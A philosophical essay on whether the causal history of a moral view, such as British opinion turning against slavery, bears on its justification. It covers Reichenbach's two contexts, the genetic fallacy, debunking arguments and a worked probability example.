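# Does it matter how a society came to hold a moral view? Discovery, justification and moral change

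## How a moral view spread and whether it is justified: two questions

Moral change is a shift in what a society holds to be right or wrong. Historians, sociologists and economists study how such shifts come about. Moral philosophers study whether the resulting views are correct. Both inquiries bear on an old question: does the way people came to hold a moral view affect whether they ought to accept it? Many views that people now hold with great confidence spread only partly through argument, with help from trade, war, migration or party politics.

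In the middle of the eighteenth century, few people in Britain objected publicly to the slave trade. Parliament outlawed the trade in 1807, and in 1833 it passed an act to end slavery in most of the empire. Suppose two people read this history and explain the change differently. One attributes it to the abolitionists, who collected testimony about the slave ships, argued from scripture and natural rights, and sent Parliament petitions with hundreds of thousands of signatures. The other attributes it to interests, and thinks that the sugar colonies had become less valuable to Britain and that politicians found abolition useful. Historians still disagree about how much each contributed.

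Suppose the reader who looks to interests is right. The fall in sugar profits would hardly make slavery acceptable, since slavery did the same things to people whatever moved the votes in Parliament. But the explanation is uncomfortable. If British opinion would not have changed had profits held up, then people in Britain today, who inherited that opinion, hold it partly because of the sugar market. The same may be true of other moral views they hold, including some they would find harder to defend.

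The two questions are easy to confuse, partly because both can begin with "why". We can ask why the British came to think slavery wrong, which is a question about causes, or why slavery is wrong, which is a question about reasons.

### Reichenbach's two contexts

The usual terms for these two questions come from the philosophy of science. Hans Reichenbach introduced "context of discovery" and "context of justification" in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). He was one of the logical empiricists, philosophers who wanted an exact account of how evidence supports scientific theories. The distinction was older, as Richardson notes in *Freedom in a Scientific Society*, but Reichenbach's book did much to make it standard.

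Reichenbach wanted to separate the theory of knowledge from sociology and psychology. A sociologist, he wrote, might report that astronomers build observatories to watch the stars, and that they are often musical and generally bourgeois. Only the link between telescopes and stars belongs to the content of astronomy. A psychologist might describe how a scientist actually thinks, but Reichenbach considered real thinking too vague, and too prone to skip steps, for any logically complete theory of knowledge to match it. He therefore told philosophers to work on a "rational reconstruction", a cleaned-up version of the reasoning with the missing links put in. He compared the difference between actual thinking and its reconstruction to the difference between how a mathematician finds a theorem and how she presents it in print.

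Aufrecht (2018), in *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts*, follows the historian Don Howard in reading Reichenbach's passage as a reply to Otto Neurath, a member of the Vienna Circle who thought that political values had a legitimate role in scientific decisions. Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, reports the philosopher Ronald Giere's suggestion that Reichenbach wanted a theory of knowledge that ruled out any division between "Jewish" and "Aryan" science. On either account, Reichenbach wanted the validity of a hypothesis to be independent of facts about the person who proposes it.

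August Kekulé's work on benzene shows the distinction at its most convincing. At a celebration in Berlin in 1890, Kekulé told an audience of chemists that he had once dozed off by the fire while writing a textbook and seen atoms twisting like snakes, until one snake seized its own tail. He said he then woke and spent the rest of the night working out the hypothesis that the carbon atoms of benzene form a closed ring. Rocke, in *It Began with a Daydream*, dates the episode to early 1862. Some scholars doubt that it happened, and one has called Kekulé a fraud. Rocke is inclined to believe him but grants that nobody can know.

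Chemists can leave the matter unsettled, because the support for the ring came from elsewhere. Benzene has six carbon and six hydrogen atoms, and the bonding rules of the time allow more than 200 ways to connect them. The evidence for the ring was a count of isomers, which are compounds made of the same atoms in different arrangements. In a symmetrical ring all six positions are alike, so replacing any one hydrogen atom should give the same compound. Replacing two should give one of three compounds, since the replacements can be side by side, one place apart or opposite each other. By 1864 laboratories were finding these numbers of isomers.

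In 1861 and 1862, Rocke writes, chemists thought that they had found two forms of benzene itself, which would have ruled out any ring hypothesis. Research in 1863 and 1864 showed that they were wrong. So if Kekulé did have his dream in 1862, the support for his idea went from poor to good while its origin stayed the same. The later objections also came from chemistry. A ring with alternating single and double bonds is not quite symmetrical, so in 1872 Kekulé suggested that the bonds rapidly change places. In a passage that Hafner (1979) quotes in *August Kekule*, he urged his colleagues to learn to dream, but to publish nothing until the waking intellect had examined it.

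### Several distinctions under one name

Philosophers have drawn the context distinction in different places, though they usually speak of it as a single distinction. Paul Hoyningen-Huene, a philosopher of science, catalogued seven versions in 1987, and Aufrecht (2010) lists them in *Values in Science*. Some separate earlier stages of research from later ones, while others separate empirical factors from logical ones or the work of historians from that of philosophers.

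According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, the distinction between discovery and justification is most commonly understood as one between conceiving a theory and assessing the support for it. The benzene story illustrates this version. The two need not happen at separate times, since people often develop an idea and assess it together. For much of the twentieth century, the distinction also divided the work between disciplines, with philosophers of science studying assessment and leaving the rest to psychologists, sociologists and historians.

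Hoyningen-Huene prefers a leaner version of the distinction, which he thinks no party to the debate has ever attacked. It separates two perspectives on the same episode, describing how someone came to accept a claim and evaluating whether the claim is justified. The context of discovery then includes more than flashes of inspiration. Leplin (1987), in *The Bearing of Discovery on Justification*, observes that it also includes descriptions of how people in fact scrutinized and judged an idea. Only the approval to which the idea is entitled belongs to the context of justification.

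A reader who explains abolition by the abolitionists' arguments is describing what happened, just as a reader who explains it by the sugar market is. Whether those arguments should have persuaded Parliament is a separate question, because bad arguments often persuade people too. So neither reader has yet given a reason to think slavery wrong, although the first has mentioned people who claimed to have one.

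Aufrecht argues that Reichenbach's own distinction was neither of these. He distinguished actual thinking from a tidied presentation of it, which had to stay faithful to the original, including its logical errors. Judging whether the reasoning is any good was a separate job, which he called the critical task and which, on Aufrecht's reading, lies outside both contexts. Her 2010 dissertation held that both of Reichenbach's contexts were descriptive. By 2018 she had softened this view and described his context of justification as only partly descriptive, because a philosopher who tidies an argument already has to consider what could justify the conclusion when choosing what to keep. Someone who treated an abolitionist petition in this way would write out its premises in order, including false ones, and only then ask whether its conclusion was justified.

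Here, "context of discovery" means the actual process, psychological or social, by which people came to hold a view, and "context of justification" means the reasons and evidence that support the view, however anyone reached it. This distinction is close to Hoyningen-Huene's lean version. It leaves the main issue open, because two questions can be distinct even when the answer to one bears on the other. In an example Ward borrows from Larry Wright, a clunking noise causes a driver to believe that the car needs servicing, and the noise is also the driver's evidence. The mistake that logic textbooks call the genetic fallacy is to assume that an account of a claim's origins is enough by itself to settle whether to accept the claim.

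### Good reasons, and believing for good reasons

"Justified" is also ambiguous. A claim has propositional justification when there are good reasons for it, whether or not anyone believes it for those reasons. A person has doxastic justification when she believes the claim for good reasons.

Take two London merchants who both think slavery wrong. One thinks so because slavery allows a person to own, sell and beat another who has done nothing to deserve it. The other has a competitor whose fortune rests on a plantation in Jamaica. He wants to ruin the man, he starts speaking at abolitionist meetings for that purpose, and after a year of speeches he sincerely believes them. (If he were only pretending, he would have no belief to assess.)

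If the reason about owning and beating people is a good one, then the claim that slavery is wrong has propositional justification, and would have it even if neither merchant had ever thought about it. Only the merchant who believes the claim for that reason has doxastic justification. His colleague's view is well supported, but he holds it on a basis that doesn't support it, like a juror who votes to convict a guilty man because she dislikes his face.

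A person's reasons for holding a belief can also change. Suppose the scheming merchant later reads a ship's surgeon's account of conditions below deck, and would now think slavery wrong even if his competitor no longer profited from it. His belief has the same origin but a better basis. An accurate history of how someone acquired a view may therefore leave out their current reasons for holding it.

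If commercial interest turned British opinion against slavery, then many of the people who changed their minds probably lacked doxastic justification when they did so. It is harder to say whether this history also weakens the case against slavery. Good reasons against slavery are still good reasons even if people ignored them. But people have to judge which reasons are good, and they do so with moral sensibilities that the same history helped to form.

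### From one chemist to a whole society

Reichenbach was considering a single thinker and a single theorem. Moral change is a harder case because a society comes to hold the view, its members hold it for different reasons, and they have no agreed test comparable to experiment.

Doxastic justification is a property of a person's belief, so to apply it to a country one must first decide whose beliefs count. It is unclear what it takes for Britain to think slavery wrong. Perhaps most people must believe it, or the law must presuppose it, or perhaps it is enough that nobody respectable will defend slavery in public. One of these conditions can hold without the others, since a member of Parliament can vote for abolition without believing that slavery is wrong. Science has some of the same trouble. Rocke writes that most German chemists soon adopted Kekulé's theory "at least as a valuable heuristic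 convention", which is weaker than believing it, and some sociologists regard discovery as something that a community negotiates. But anyone who is unsure what the chemists believed can still check the published argument for the benzene ring.

Britons who opposed slavery did so for different reasons. Some had religious convictions, some were shocked by testimony, some followed their neighbours, and some, no doubt, wanted to spite a competitor. The question "Did they hold the view for good reasons?" therefore has no single answer. At best, we can say what proportion did, and that proportion may shift from one decade to the next. The history also has to explain why so many people came to condemn slavery when they did, since others, including the enslaved, had condemned it long before 1807. For moral change, then, the context of discovery has more to do with how a view spread than with who first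 thought of it.

The lack of an agreed test for moral views probably matters most. A chemist who detested Kekulé could still test his theory by counting isomers, which is why the dream is easy to set aside. According to Larry Laudan's history, as Aufrecht reports it, Bacon, Descartes and Newton held that a theory earns acceptance by following in the right way from observations, so how it was reached matters. The prevailing view now is that a theory earns acceptance when its consequences agree with observation, and Reichenbach's dismissal of discovery reflects that view. Nobody has found an observation that a planter and an abolitionist would both have accepted as settling their dispute. People do examine moral claims by looking for inconsistencies, comparing a principle with their judgements about particular cases, and imagining themselves in someone else's place. But they disagree about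 how much this proves, and the judgements they use as data may themselves be products of the history in question.

Even in science, discovery and justification are harder to separate than the benzene story suggests. Friedrich Steinle, whose work Aufrecht discusses, studied the eighteenth-century experiments that led Charles Dufay to the idea of two electricities. He concludes that we can separate a claim's validity from its origin only while the concepts involved stay fixed. The quarrel over slavery was partly about concepts, such as what can be property and who counts as a person. Kathleen Okruhlik adds that a test compares only the theories that someone has proposed. Her example is a set of rival explanations of spatial ability, all of which assumed that men have more of it and that the cause is biological. Even the most rigorous test would have led researchers to choose an explanation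 that shared those assumptions. Moral debate can be narrow in the same way. When Parliament ended slavery, it compensated the owners and paid nothing to the people they had owned. People who debated only schemes of that kind could have found the best one without showing that any of them was just.

Since there is no agreed test to appeal to, it helps to describe a moral change without judging it. Moral progress is a moral change for the better, and many moral changes are not improvements. In the seventeenth century, for example, English colonists in America came to accept, and wrote into law, that Africans and their children could be property for life. A historian can show that British opinion about slavery changed between 1780 and 1833 without taking any position on slavery. Calling that change progress requires a position and reasons for it, and those reasons belong to the context of justification.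 Someone who begins by calling abolition progress has already assumed that the new opinion was right, and has left no room to ask whether its causes give any reason to doubt it. An improvement can also happen without a moral change. A government short of soldiers might free its slaves in exchange for service while hardly anyone's opinion of slavery changed.

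## The charge that judging a view by its origin is a fallacy

Anyone who concluded from the fall in sugar profits that slavery was acceptable after all would be committing the genetic fallacy (the name comes from "genesis"). People also make the same charge against anyone who thinks the history of a moral view matters at all, but it is much weaker there.

### From Cohen and Nagel to the textbooks

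The name dates from the 1920s or 1930s. Mortimer Adler complained of a "fallacy of genetic interpretation" in a 1926 review of Will Durant's *The Story of Philosophy*. Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel usually get the credit for the present term, "genetic fallacy", which they used in *An Introduction to Logic and Scientific Method* (1934). Srinivasan points out in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* that they had two mistakes in mind. One is to assume that whatever is logically simpler must have come first in time. Early modern writers did this when they worked out, without evidence, how the first humans must have invented language or agreed to set up a government. The other is to suppose that the history of a science, an art or a social institution can replace an analysis of its structure.

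Someone could make that second mistake about slavery without judging any belief true or false. He might describe how the plantations grew and think this explains what it is for one person to own another.

The term "genetic fallacy" had earlier referred to a mistake about institutions and their structure. In his textbook *Logic* (1963), Wesley Salmon applied it to beliefs and their support, which is closer to its current meaning. In a passage that Ward quotes, Salmon uses the term for the mistake of confusing Reichenbach's two contexts, as when someone explains how a belief arose instead of supporting it. Abraham Kaplan similarly defines the fallacy as judging the truth of an assertion by its source instead of by the evidence or argument available for it.

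Textbook authors still disagree about whether praising a belief for its origin can commit the genetic fallacy. *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement 2002) compares their definitions. For some, such as Werkmeister and Yanal, any verdict on a belief because of its history, favourable or not, can be an instance of the fallacy. Others, such as Huppé and Kaminsky, count only attempts to reject a belief. Morris Engel defines the fallacy as trying to prove a conclusion false by condemning its source, but adds that how an idea originated "is irrelevant to its viability". If that is right, Klement remarks, praising the source should be just as fallacious. The Fallacy Files entry *Genetic Fallacy* treats endorsing and condemning alike, which is more consistent.

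The definitions also differ in how much reasoning they count as fallacious. For Srinivasan, the fallacy is to suppose that there is a general entailment from a belief's origin to its truth or falsity. Someone who merely becomes less confident in a belief after learning its history does not commit this fallacy, but she still makes a mistake if origins are irrelevant, as Engel holds. *Genetic Fallacy* (2018), a chapter in the collection *Bad Arguments*, states more cautiously that the origin of a claim "may be irrelevant" to its truth, and defines the fallacy as drawing a conclusion from origin alone.

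### The argument behind the charge

In its strong version, the charge rests on a short argument:

1. Whether a claim is true depends on its content, that is, on whether things are as the claim describes them.
2. The causes of people's belief in the claim are no part of that content.
3. So the causes of the belief show nothing about whether the claim is true.

Klement illustrates the first step with the belief that the cat is on the mat. If the cat is there, the belief is true whether a priest or a convict holds it, and whether it came from eyesight or a blow to the head. Similarly, if slavery is wrong, the motives of British voters seem to be no part of what makes it wrong. Even someone who thinks "wrong" simply means "condemned by my society" could agree with most of this, since on that theory it matters that Britons condemn slavery, but not what led them to do so.

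The second step has exceptions. Some beliefs are about beliefs, and their own history can refute them. Klement's example is the belief that all beliefs come from perception, which is false if that belief itself came from somewhere else. Some philosophers also think that a word's history helps to determine what it refers to, in which case causes do affect a belief's content. Neither exception gives much help to someone who defends slavery by arguing that opposition to it arose from the sugar market. The claim that slavery is wrong is not about anyone's beliefs, and the price of sugar had no evident part in giving the word "slavery" its meaning.

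The argument fails at its third step. The height of the mercury in a thermometer does not make a day cold, but it shows that the day is cold, because the temperature controls the mercury. Similarly, the causes of a belief can indicate whether it is true even if they are not part of its content. The first two steps do not rule this out, because they do not show that the causes of the belief are unconnected to the facts it is about. They support only the weaker conclusion that the causes of a belief do not make it true or false.

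That weaker conclusion is enough to answer many bad arguments. Suppose abolition served Britain's manufacturers and would have failed without them, and someone infers that slavery was not wrong. The inference needs a further premise, perhaps that any moral view is false if it spread because it served manufacturers. But manufacturers also gain when people believe it is wrong to steal cloth or burn down mills. Ward shows that adding a universal premise can always make arguments of this kind valid, but the premise will usually be false. He imagines a man who believes that the cube root of 27 is 3 only because he hit his head as a child. The man's belief is true, so not every belief caused by a head injury is false.

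A more modest premise might be that most moral views that spread in this way are false. To support it, someone would have to count the false views in a good sample, which would require a way of recognising them other than by their origin. If she had one, she could apply it directly to the view about slavery.

The error is easier to miss in the opposite inference, that slavery was wrong because brave people fought to end it, since most readers accept the conclusion. Klement's parallel is a politician who takes a position on gun control even though it costs her campaign contributions. We may admire her, but her position could still be mistaken. Courage is good evidence that a person means what she says, and it rules out the suspicion that she is speaking for gain. It is much weaker evidence that she is right, since soldiers also fought bravely for the slaveholding states of the American South.

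### Five ways to argue from the origin of a belief

Klement describes several forms of argument that run from the origin of a belief to its truth or falsity without any fallacy. In the first five, some person or group believes a claim *p*, and the argument continues as follows:

1. The belief results from a chain of causes that includes the state of affairs making *p* true. So *p* is true.
2. The belief results from a highly reliable process, one that yields true beliefs much more often than false ones. So *p* is true.
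3. The belief results from a chain of causes that includes a state of affairs making *p* false. So *p* is false.
4. The belief results from a highly anti-reliable process, one that yields false beliefs much more often than true ones. So *p* is false.
5. The belief results from a chain of causes that includes some other state of affairs *q*, and if *q* holds, then *p* is likely or certain. So *p* is true.

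If the cat's being on the mat helped to cause my belief that it is there, then my belief is true. No argument could be tighter, but it is hardly ever useful, because I can't know that the cat caused my belief unless I already know that the cat is there. The same difficulty arises with slavery. A ship's surgeon may condemn the trade because of the suffering he saw below deck. Before anyone could use this history to prove him right, they would have to establish that the suffering makes the trade wrong, and a planter would dispute exactly that. (Klement has further schemes, which start from the existence of a belief and infer its truth from the best explanation of it. He thinks they are less open to this complaint.)

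The argument from a reliable process is more useful. Klement gives the example of a person with 20/20 vision who looks at a medium-sized object from three to ten feet away in broad daylight. Such a person is almost always right about what she sees, so if that is how she came to believe that the cat is on the mat, then the cat is very probably on the mat. She could be wrong, so the argument is strong but not deductively valid. One can accept it without accepting reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified only if a reliable process produced it, but one must know that the process is reliable. People can check eyesight by walking over and touching the cat, but they have no comparable check on moral judgement.

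The fifth form fits many of the facts that the debate over slavery depended on. Suppose a member of Parliament reads ships' logs that record the deaths of captives during the crossing, and concludes that many die. Captains had little reason to invent deaths, so the recorded deaths probably happened, and the history of his belief supports it. But that history supports his belief that the trade is wrong only together with the moral premise that a trade which kills so many people is wrong, and the logs can't supply that premise.

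The two arguments that conclude a belief is false rarely apply. One requires the fact that makes the belief false to also cause people to hold it, which happens only in odd circumstances. Klement's example is a set of mirrors that makes a cat under the mat appear to be on top of it. The other requires an anti-reliable process, which is also unusual. He suggests teenagers determined to believe the opposite of whatever their parents believe.

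### Why an unreliable source does not show a belief to be false

So a good source counts in favour of a belief, but a bad source does not generally count against it. Klement explains this with the magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions. Nobody should trust it, but about half its answers are right, so the fact that an answer came from the toy is no reason to think it false.

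Suppose you have no idea whether the answer to a question is yes or no, so you give each a probability of 50 per cent. A source then answers yes. If the source is right nine times in ten, whichever answer is correct, the probability of yes rises to 90 per cent. If the source's answers are unrelated to the truth, like an eight-ball's, the probability stays at 50 per cent. It falls to 10 per cent only if the source is wrong nine times in ten, and such a source would still be quite valuable because you could believe the opposite of what it told you.

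To refute a moral view by its origin, then, a critic has to show that the source is anti-reliable, meaning that it usually produces false beliefs and is not merely unreliable. Critics seldom try to show this. Ward reads the feminist theorist Jane Flax as holding that a belief should be rejected as distorted if it originated with a man in a patriarchal society. That argument needs the premise that male bias usually leads to false beliefs. Klement notes that Margaret Crouch has read some feminist authors as making this claim, but that she thinks it faces serious problems.

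The planters are a harder case. They had every reason to want slavery to be acceptable, and Klement classes wishful thinking, like the eight-ball, as unreliable but not anti-reliable. That seems right in general, but when the truth is unwelcome, people who believe what they wish will be wrong again and again. If slavery is wrong, wishful thinking was bound to mislead the planters who relied on it. This can't show that slavery is wrong, though, because we have to know that already to know that the planters' wishes misled them.

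The eight-ball comparison also depends on there being only two answers. If someone picks the number of deaths on a voyage at random, the number will almost certainly be wrong. Klement makes a similar point when he suggests that trusting an astrologer's very detailed predictions might be anti-reliable. Moral views can be detailed too. A plan to end slavery on a certain date, with a certain sum for each owner, is one of countless possible plans. If Parliament chose it purely by horse-trading, it is very unlikely to be the best, because each plan had only a small chance of being the best to begin with and the horse-trading did nothing to improve that chance.

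Learning that a source is bad can still change what one should believe. Ward considers a man whose paranoid schizophrenia leads him to claim that someone is closely monitoring his daily activities. Ward points out that the claim may well be true, since people who worry about him may be keeping watch. In *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Maarten Boudry draws the opposite lesson from a similar case. If a friend tells you that the CIA is tapping his phone, and you then learn that he suffers from persecutory delusions, you will stop taking the claim seriously.

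The two verdicts are compatible. In each case the diagnosis removes the support that the man's word gave his claim (philosophers call this undercutting), so the claim is now only as likely as it was without his word. The CIA taps few phones, whereas worried relatives often keep an eye on someone who is ill. If commercial interest explains why the British came to condemn slavery, the fact that they condemned it may be weak evidence that it was wrong. The case against slavery then has to rest on other grounds, and there are plenty, beginning with what owners were free to do to the people they owned.

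### When it is reasonable to ask where a view came from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, begins *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008) by finding it strange that judging a belief by its origin should count as a fallacy. He asks what determines how reliable a belief is, if its causes do not. People who can't evaluate a chess position can sensibly trust a move that the computer Deep Blue recommends because they understand how its program searches for moves, and this trust is based on the recommendation's origin.

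Yudkowsky answers that a belief's original cause differs from its current standing, which depends on everything now known for and against it. Chemists have so much evidence for the benzene ring that it would make no difference if the idea had come from a fraudulent spiritualist. Where such clear evidence is missing, he says, people do need to consider the source. For example, they should give more weight to experts than to amateurs and be wary of ideas they first heard from someone they now distrust. He thinks an appeal to origins becomes a fallacy when the belief has other justifications and the accuser talks as if its origin had settled the matter. He also passes on a suggestion from a reader, Hal Finney, to call the legitimate kind of appeal the "genetic heuristic".

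Yudkowsky adds that people who lose faith in a source should doubt everything they learned from it, but should not assume the opposite, because a bad source is not reliably wrong. Suppose a woman's devout grandmother taught her that slavery and working on Sunday are sins, and the woman no longer believes in God. On this advice, she should re-examine both views. She will quickly find reasons to condemn slavery that do not depend on scripture, but she may find none for the rule about Sundays. The views' shared origin gave her a reason to check them, but it can't be what makes one better supported than the other.

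This advice is harder to apply to morality than to chemistry, since people who disagree about a moral question have no agreed test to settle it. A strict reading of Yudkowsky's rule would therefore make the origins of nearly all moral views relevant. But a reason can be strong without evidence like a count of isomers, so it is more plausible that a view's history matters less as the reasons for it get better.

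Boudry reaches much the same rule using the example of tobacco. Nazi Germany, he reports, was the first country to pass a public smoking ban, and the tobacco industry used this fact when other countries later considered bans. The argument is worthless because independent evidence that smoking is harmful is overwhelming. Where people lack such evidence, Boudry thinks a belief's origin is very informative. His example is religious belief. He argues that psychologists can explain both the belief and the intuitions people offer in support of it, such as the impression that nature looks designed. This is relevant to ethics because ethical arguments also rely on intuitions.

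But Boudry goes too far when he denies any principled distinction between reasons for a belief and causal explanations of it. His treatment of smoking relies on that distinction. The tobacco companies may have been right about how the first ban came about, but this did not weaken the medical evidence.

Ward offers a narrower defence of what he calls genealogical critiques, which are attempts to discredit a belief by exposing where it came from. He concedes that they fail as refutations, for the reasons already given, but thinks they work better as challenges to a premise. Most people who make a claim can offer an argument for it, and the argument will have premises that they take for granted. If a critic can show that fear, desire or money inclined them to accept one of those premises, they should re-examine it, though it may turn out to be true. Ward gives the example of researchers who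 take money from a drug company and then publish results favourable to its product. Their funding does not show that the results are wrong, but it is a good reason to examine the methods more closely than usual.

Similarly, suppose a planter assures a parliamentary committee that the people on his estate are well fed and content, and his income depends on the committee believing him. The committee can't conclude that he is lying, but it would be foolish not to ask someone else. Most of Ward's restrictions apply here. The critique concerns one witness and one premise, and it leaves open whether someone else could defend the same claim with better evidence. It calls into question the planter's own justification for the claim. In the terms used for the two London merchants, this is doxastic rather than propositional justification.

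Ward's defence is most convincing for factual premises, because they can be checked against other evidence. A committee can compare the planter's account with a surgeon's, and a medical journal can compare a company's trial with an independent one. When the suspect premise is moral, for instance that property rights outweigh a slave's claim to freedom, re-examining it means thinking about it again, and the people doing so may share the bias they are trying to detect.

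### What survives of the charge

Origin alone never refutes a moral view, and the apparent exceptions all rely on some further fact. Srinivasan mentions a belief acquired from an omniscient deity who always lies, and such a belief would certainly be false. But its origin refutes it only when combined with the deity's perfect record of lying, and nobody has established a similar record for sugar merchants or members of Parliament.

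Good arguments also stay good whatever made people listen to them. Suppose the merchant who wanted to ruin his competitor gave the same speeches as his sincere colleague. The reasons against slavery in both men's speeches would be equally strong. If falling profits made Parliament readier to hear those reasons, that did not make the reasons any stronger or weaker.

This is reassuring to someone who can state the reasons for her view and has examined them. But most people who condemn slavery today took that view from the people they grew up among, and have never had to defend it. In 1740 a merchant's son in Bristol could have learned from his parents, church and neighbours that there was nothing wrong with the slave trade, and someone growing up there now learns the opposite from much the same sources. Srinivasan asks whether contrary beliefs would have seemed just as true to her if she had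 been raised with them. Someone raised in Bristol today can give reasons for condemning the slave trade, but when asked why they convince her, she may have little to appeal to except a moral sense she acquired along with the view. In that case, the history of how her society came to condemn slavery may be some of the best evidence she has about whether to trust her judgement.

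## When the origin of a view is evidence about its reliability

People often believe something because it seems obvious or because nearly everyone accepts it, and this is usually sensible. A layperson who can't follow the chemistry of benzene still has good reason to accept that its molecule is a ring, because almost every chemist does. But the chemists' agreement is a reason to believe this only because their opinions depend on evidence. If they all accepted it because a patron paid them to, their agreement would be no reason to believe it, even though benzene would have the same structure.

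Moral agreement can lose its value as evidence because of how it arose. Suppose a woman who grew up in Bristol finds the slave trade plainly wrong, then learns that her upbringing would have made it seem wrong to her whether or not it was. Her impression is then no evidence that the trade is wrong, and neither is the agreement of neighbours who had the same upbringing. Someone who argues this way claims only that a view's history can show that holding it, or finding it obvious, is poor evidence for it.

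### Undercutting and rebutting

The philosopher John Pollock popularised the idea of a defeater, roughly a condition that gives someone reason to withhold a belief she would otherwise be justified in holding. *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics* (Mogensen 2014) describes two widely recognised kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the contrary. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the grounds for the belief or on the method that produced it, which removes the support for the belief without showing it to be false.

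Suppose a surgeon tells a member of Parliament that a hundred captives died on a voyage, and the member believes him. If the member then learns that the ship's log records forty deaths, he has a rebutting defeater, which is evidence that his belief is false. If he learns instead that the surgeon never sailed on that ship, he has an undercutting defeater, because he has lost his reason for believing the figure of a hundred but has no new reason to believe any other.

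One discovery can both count against a claim and cast doubt on its source. If the log contradicts the surgeon's figure, and nothing suggests he merely misremembered, the member has reason to doubt his other figures as well. Defeaters can themselves be defeated. For example, the member might learn that the surgeon, though never aboard, had copied his figure from the notes of someone who was.

Internalists hold that whether a belief is justified depends only on factors internal to the believer, while externalists think it can also depend on facts she may not know, such as whether her method is reliable. Mogensen points out that both camps can accept that evidence of unreliability defeats a belief, even when that evidence is misleading. So a reader who trusts a book's persuasive but mistaken claim that British opinion on abolition simply followed the price of sugar may have to become less sure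 of views she inherited from good sources.

### Kahane's schema

A debunking explanation is an account of a belief's causes that is meant to lower confidence in it. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the arguments that use such explanations a common form:

1. Causal premise: some process explains a person's belief that *p*.
2. Epistemic premise: that process is off-track.
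3. Conclusion: the person's belief that *p* is unjustified.

An off-track process is a way of forming beliefs whose results do not depend on whether the beliefs are true. Deciding what to believe by flipping a coin is the simplest example, but most off-track processes are not random. Kahane describes a doting mother who would admire her son whatever he did. Her opinion of him is entirely predictable, but it carries no information about his conduct.

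An argument of this form avoids the genetic fallacy. Kahane notes that every belief has causes, so he gives no weight to the mere existence of a causal explanation. The argument fails unless someone can defend its epistemic premise. Even if it succeeds, it shows only that a person isn't justified in believing *p*, not that *p* is false. A planter who debunked the opinion of every abolitionist in Britain would still need an argument for slavery, and his own opinion might be debunked too.

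For a debunking argument to work, its causal premise must show that an off-track process explains the belief so fully that it leaves no room for anything that tracks the truth. Kahane supposes that Einstein might have neglected physics, and never come to believe in relativity, if he had been a better musician. This does not discredit his belief, because his lack of musical talent only helped lead him to the evidence. The claim that members of Parliament would not have read the surgeons' testimony if sugar had stayed profitable also fails to meet this standard, because the testimony may still be what persuaded them.

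Later reasoning can also justify a belief that had an unreliable origin. Some writers have speculated that Karl Marx developed his views on alienation because he had a painful skin disease that causes self-loathing. Even if he did, Kahane says, the disease might have led him to look for good reasons, which might then have sustained the belief. But those reasons don't justify the belief if the same influence also determined which ones he found convincing. Further reading doesn't make the views of the merchant who turned abolitionist out of spite any better justified if he is persuaded by certain pamphlets only because of his spite.

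So a sketch of how a view might have arisen is rarely enough to discredit it. Kahane complains that writers in the humanities and social sciences often propose a surprising hypothesis about the causes of a view, treat it as established, and then declare the view discredited. The claim that the sugar market explains British opposition to slavery, without any influence from testimony or argument, would need far better evidence than a correlation between the two.

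Some debunking explanations apply to a group even if none of its members reasoned badly. Philosophers widely reject the theory that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, usually on the grounds that they would not plug into Robert Nozick's imaginary "experience machine", which supplies any pleasant experience on demand. Tim Mulgan, whom Kahane cites, points out that many undergraduates don't find this example convincing, and that few of those undergraduates become professional philosophers. If so, the agreement among professionals partly reflects who stayed in the subject, which makes it weaker evidence against the theory than their numbers suggest, even though each of them may have thought carefully.

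### How much agreement is worth

Suppose a reader has no idea whether a moral view is correct and gives it a probability of 0.5. She then learns that a society has adopted it.

Suppose the society forms its moral views by process A, which leads it to adopt a view with probability 0.8 if the view is correct and 0.2 if it is not. Out of 100 proposed views, of which 50 are correct, it will adopt 40 correct ones and 10 incorrect ones. Four in five of the views it adopts are correct, so the reader's confidence in an adopted view should rise to 0.8.

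Now suppose the society uses process B, which leads it to adopt a view with probability 0.6 whether or not the view is correct. It will adopt 30 of the correct views and 30 of the incorrect ones, so the reader's confidence should stay at 0.5. Process B is off-track, and it still would be if the society adopted nine views in ten, or one in ten, as long as the rate was the same for correct and incorrect views.

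More often, the reader will not know which process produced the view. If she thinks A and B equally likely, the chance that the society would adopt the view is 0.7 if it is correct (the average of 0.8 and 0.6) and 0.4 if it is not (the average of 0.2 and 0.6). Her confidence should be 0.7 divided by 1.1, or about 0.64. This is slightly less than halfway between 0.5 and 0.8 because process B adopts more views overall, so the view's adoption is slight evidence that B produced it.

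Next, the reader finds an argument for the view, whose quality she can judge without relying on what the society thinks. Suppose she would be three times as likely to find an argument this good if the view were correct as if it were not. This is a likelihood ratio of 3, so it triples her odds that the view is correct. Under process B, her odds rise from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 0.75. Under process A, they rise from 4:1 to 12:1, a probability of about 0.92.

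| How the society came to adopt the view | Confidence from its agreement alone | Confidence after the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Process A | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Process B | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| A or B, equally likely | 0.64 | 0.84 |

If the reader first assumes process A and then learns that it was process B, her confidence falls from 0.92 to 0.75. This removes all the support that the society's agreement had added, but the argument still triples her odds.

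In a passage that Kahane quotes, Derek Parfit drew nearly the same lesson about people's attitudes to time, such as minding future pain more than past pain. He thought that an evolutionary explanation of such an attitude is neutral about whether it is justified, with one exception. If someone argues that an attitude must be justified because everyone has it, the explanation defeats that argument, since everyone would have the attitude whether or not it was justified, but it doesn't settle whether the attitude is justified.

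The same calculation applies to the agreement of earlier generations. Most Britons in 1740 accepted the slave trade. If they formed their opinions by something like process A, their failure to condemn the trade would be evidence in its favour, and would lower the reader's confidence that it was wrong from 0.5 to 0.2. If they used something like process B, it would show very little. Someone who dismisses abolitionist opinion as a product of commercial interest should therefore check whether commercial interest also explains the opinion it replaced.

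The example also treats a whole society as a single source. If everyone who signed the abolitionists' petitions had judged the matter separately, their signatures together would have been overwhelming evidence, even if each person's judgement was only slightly reliable. But if most people signed because their neighbours had, the later signatures add little to the evidence from the first few.

### Would you have believed otherwise elsewhere?

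The reader in the example knows the two processes and their success rates. Most people know only that they would probably hold different views if they had grown up elsewhere. Philosophers disagree about whether this alone is a reason to doubt their views.

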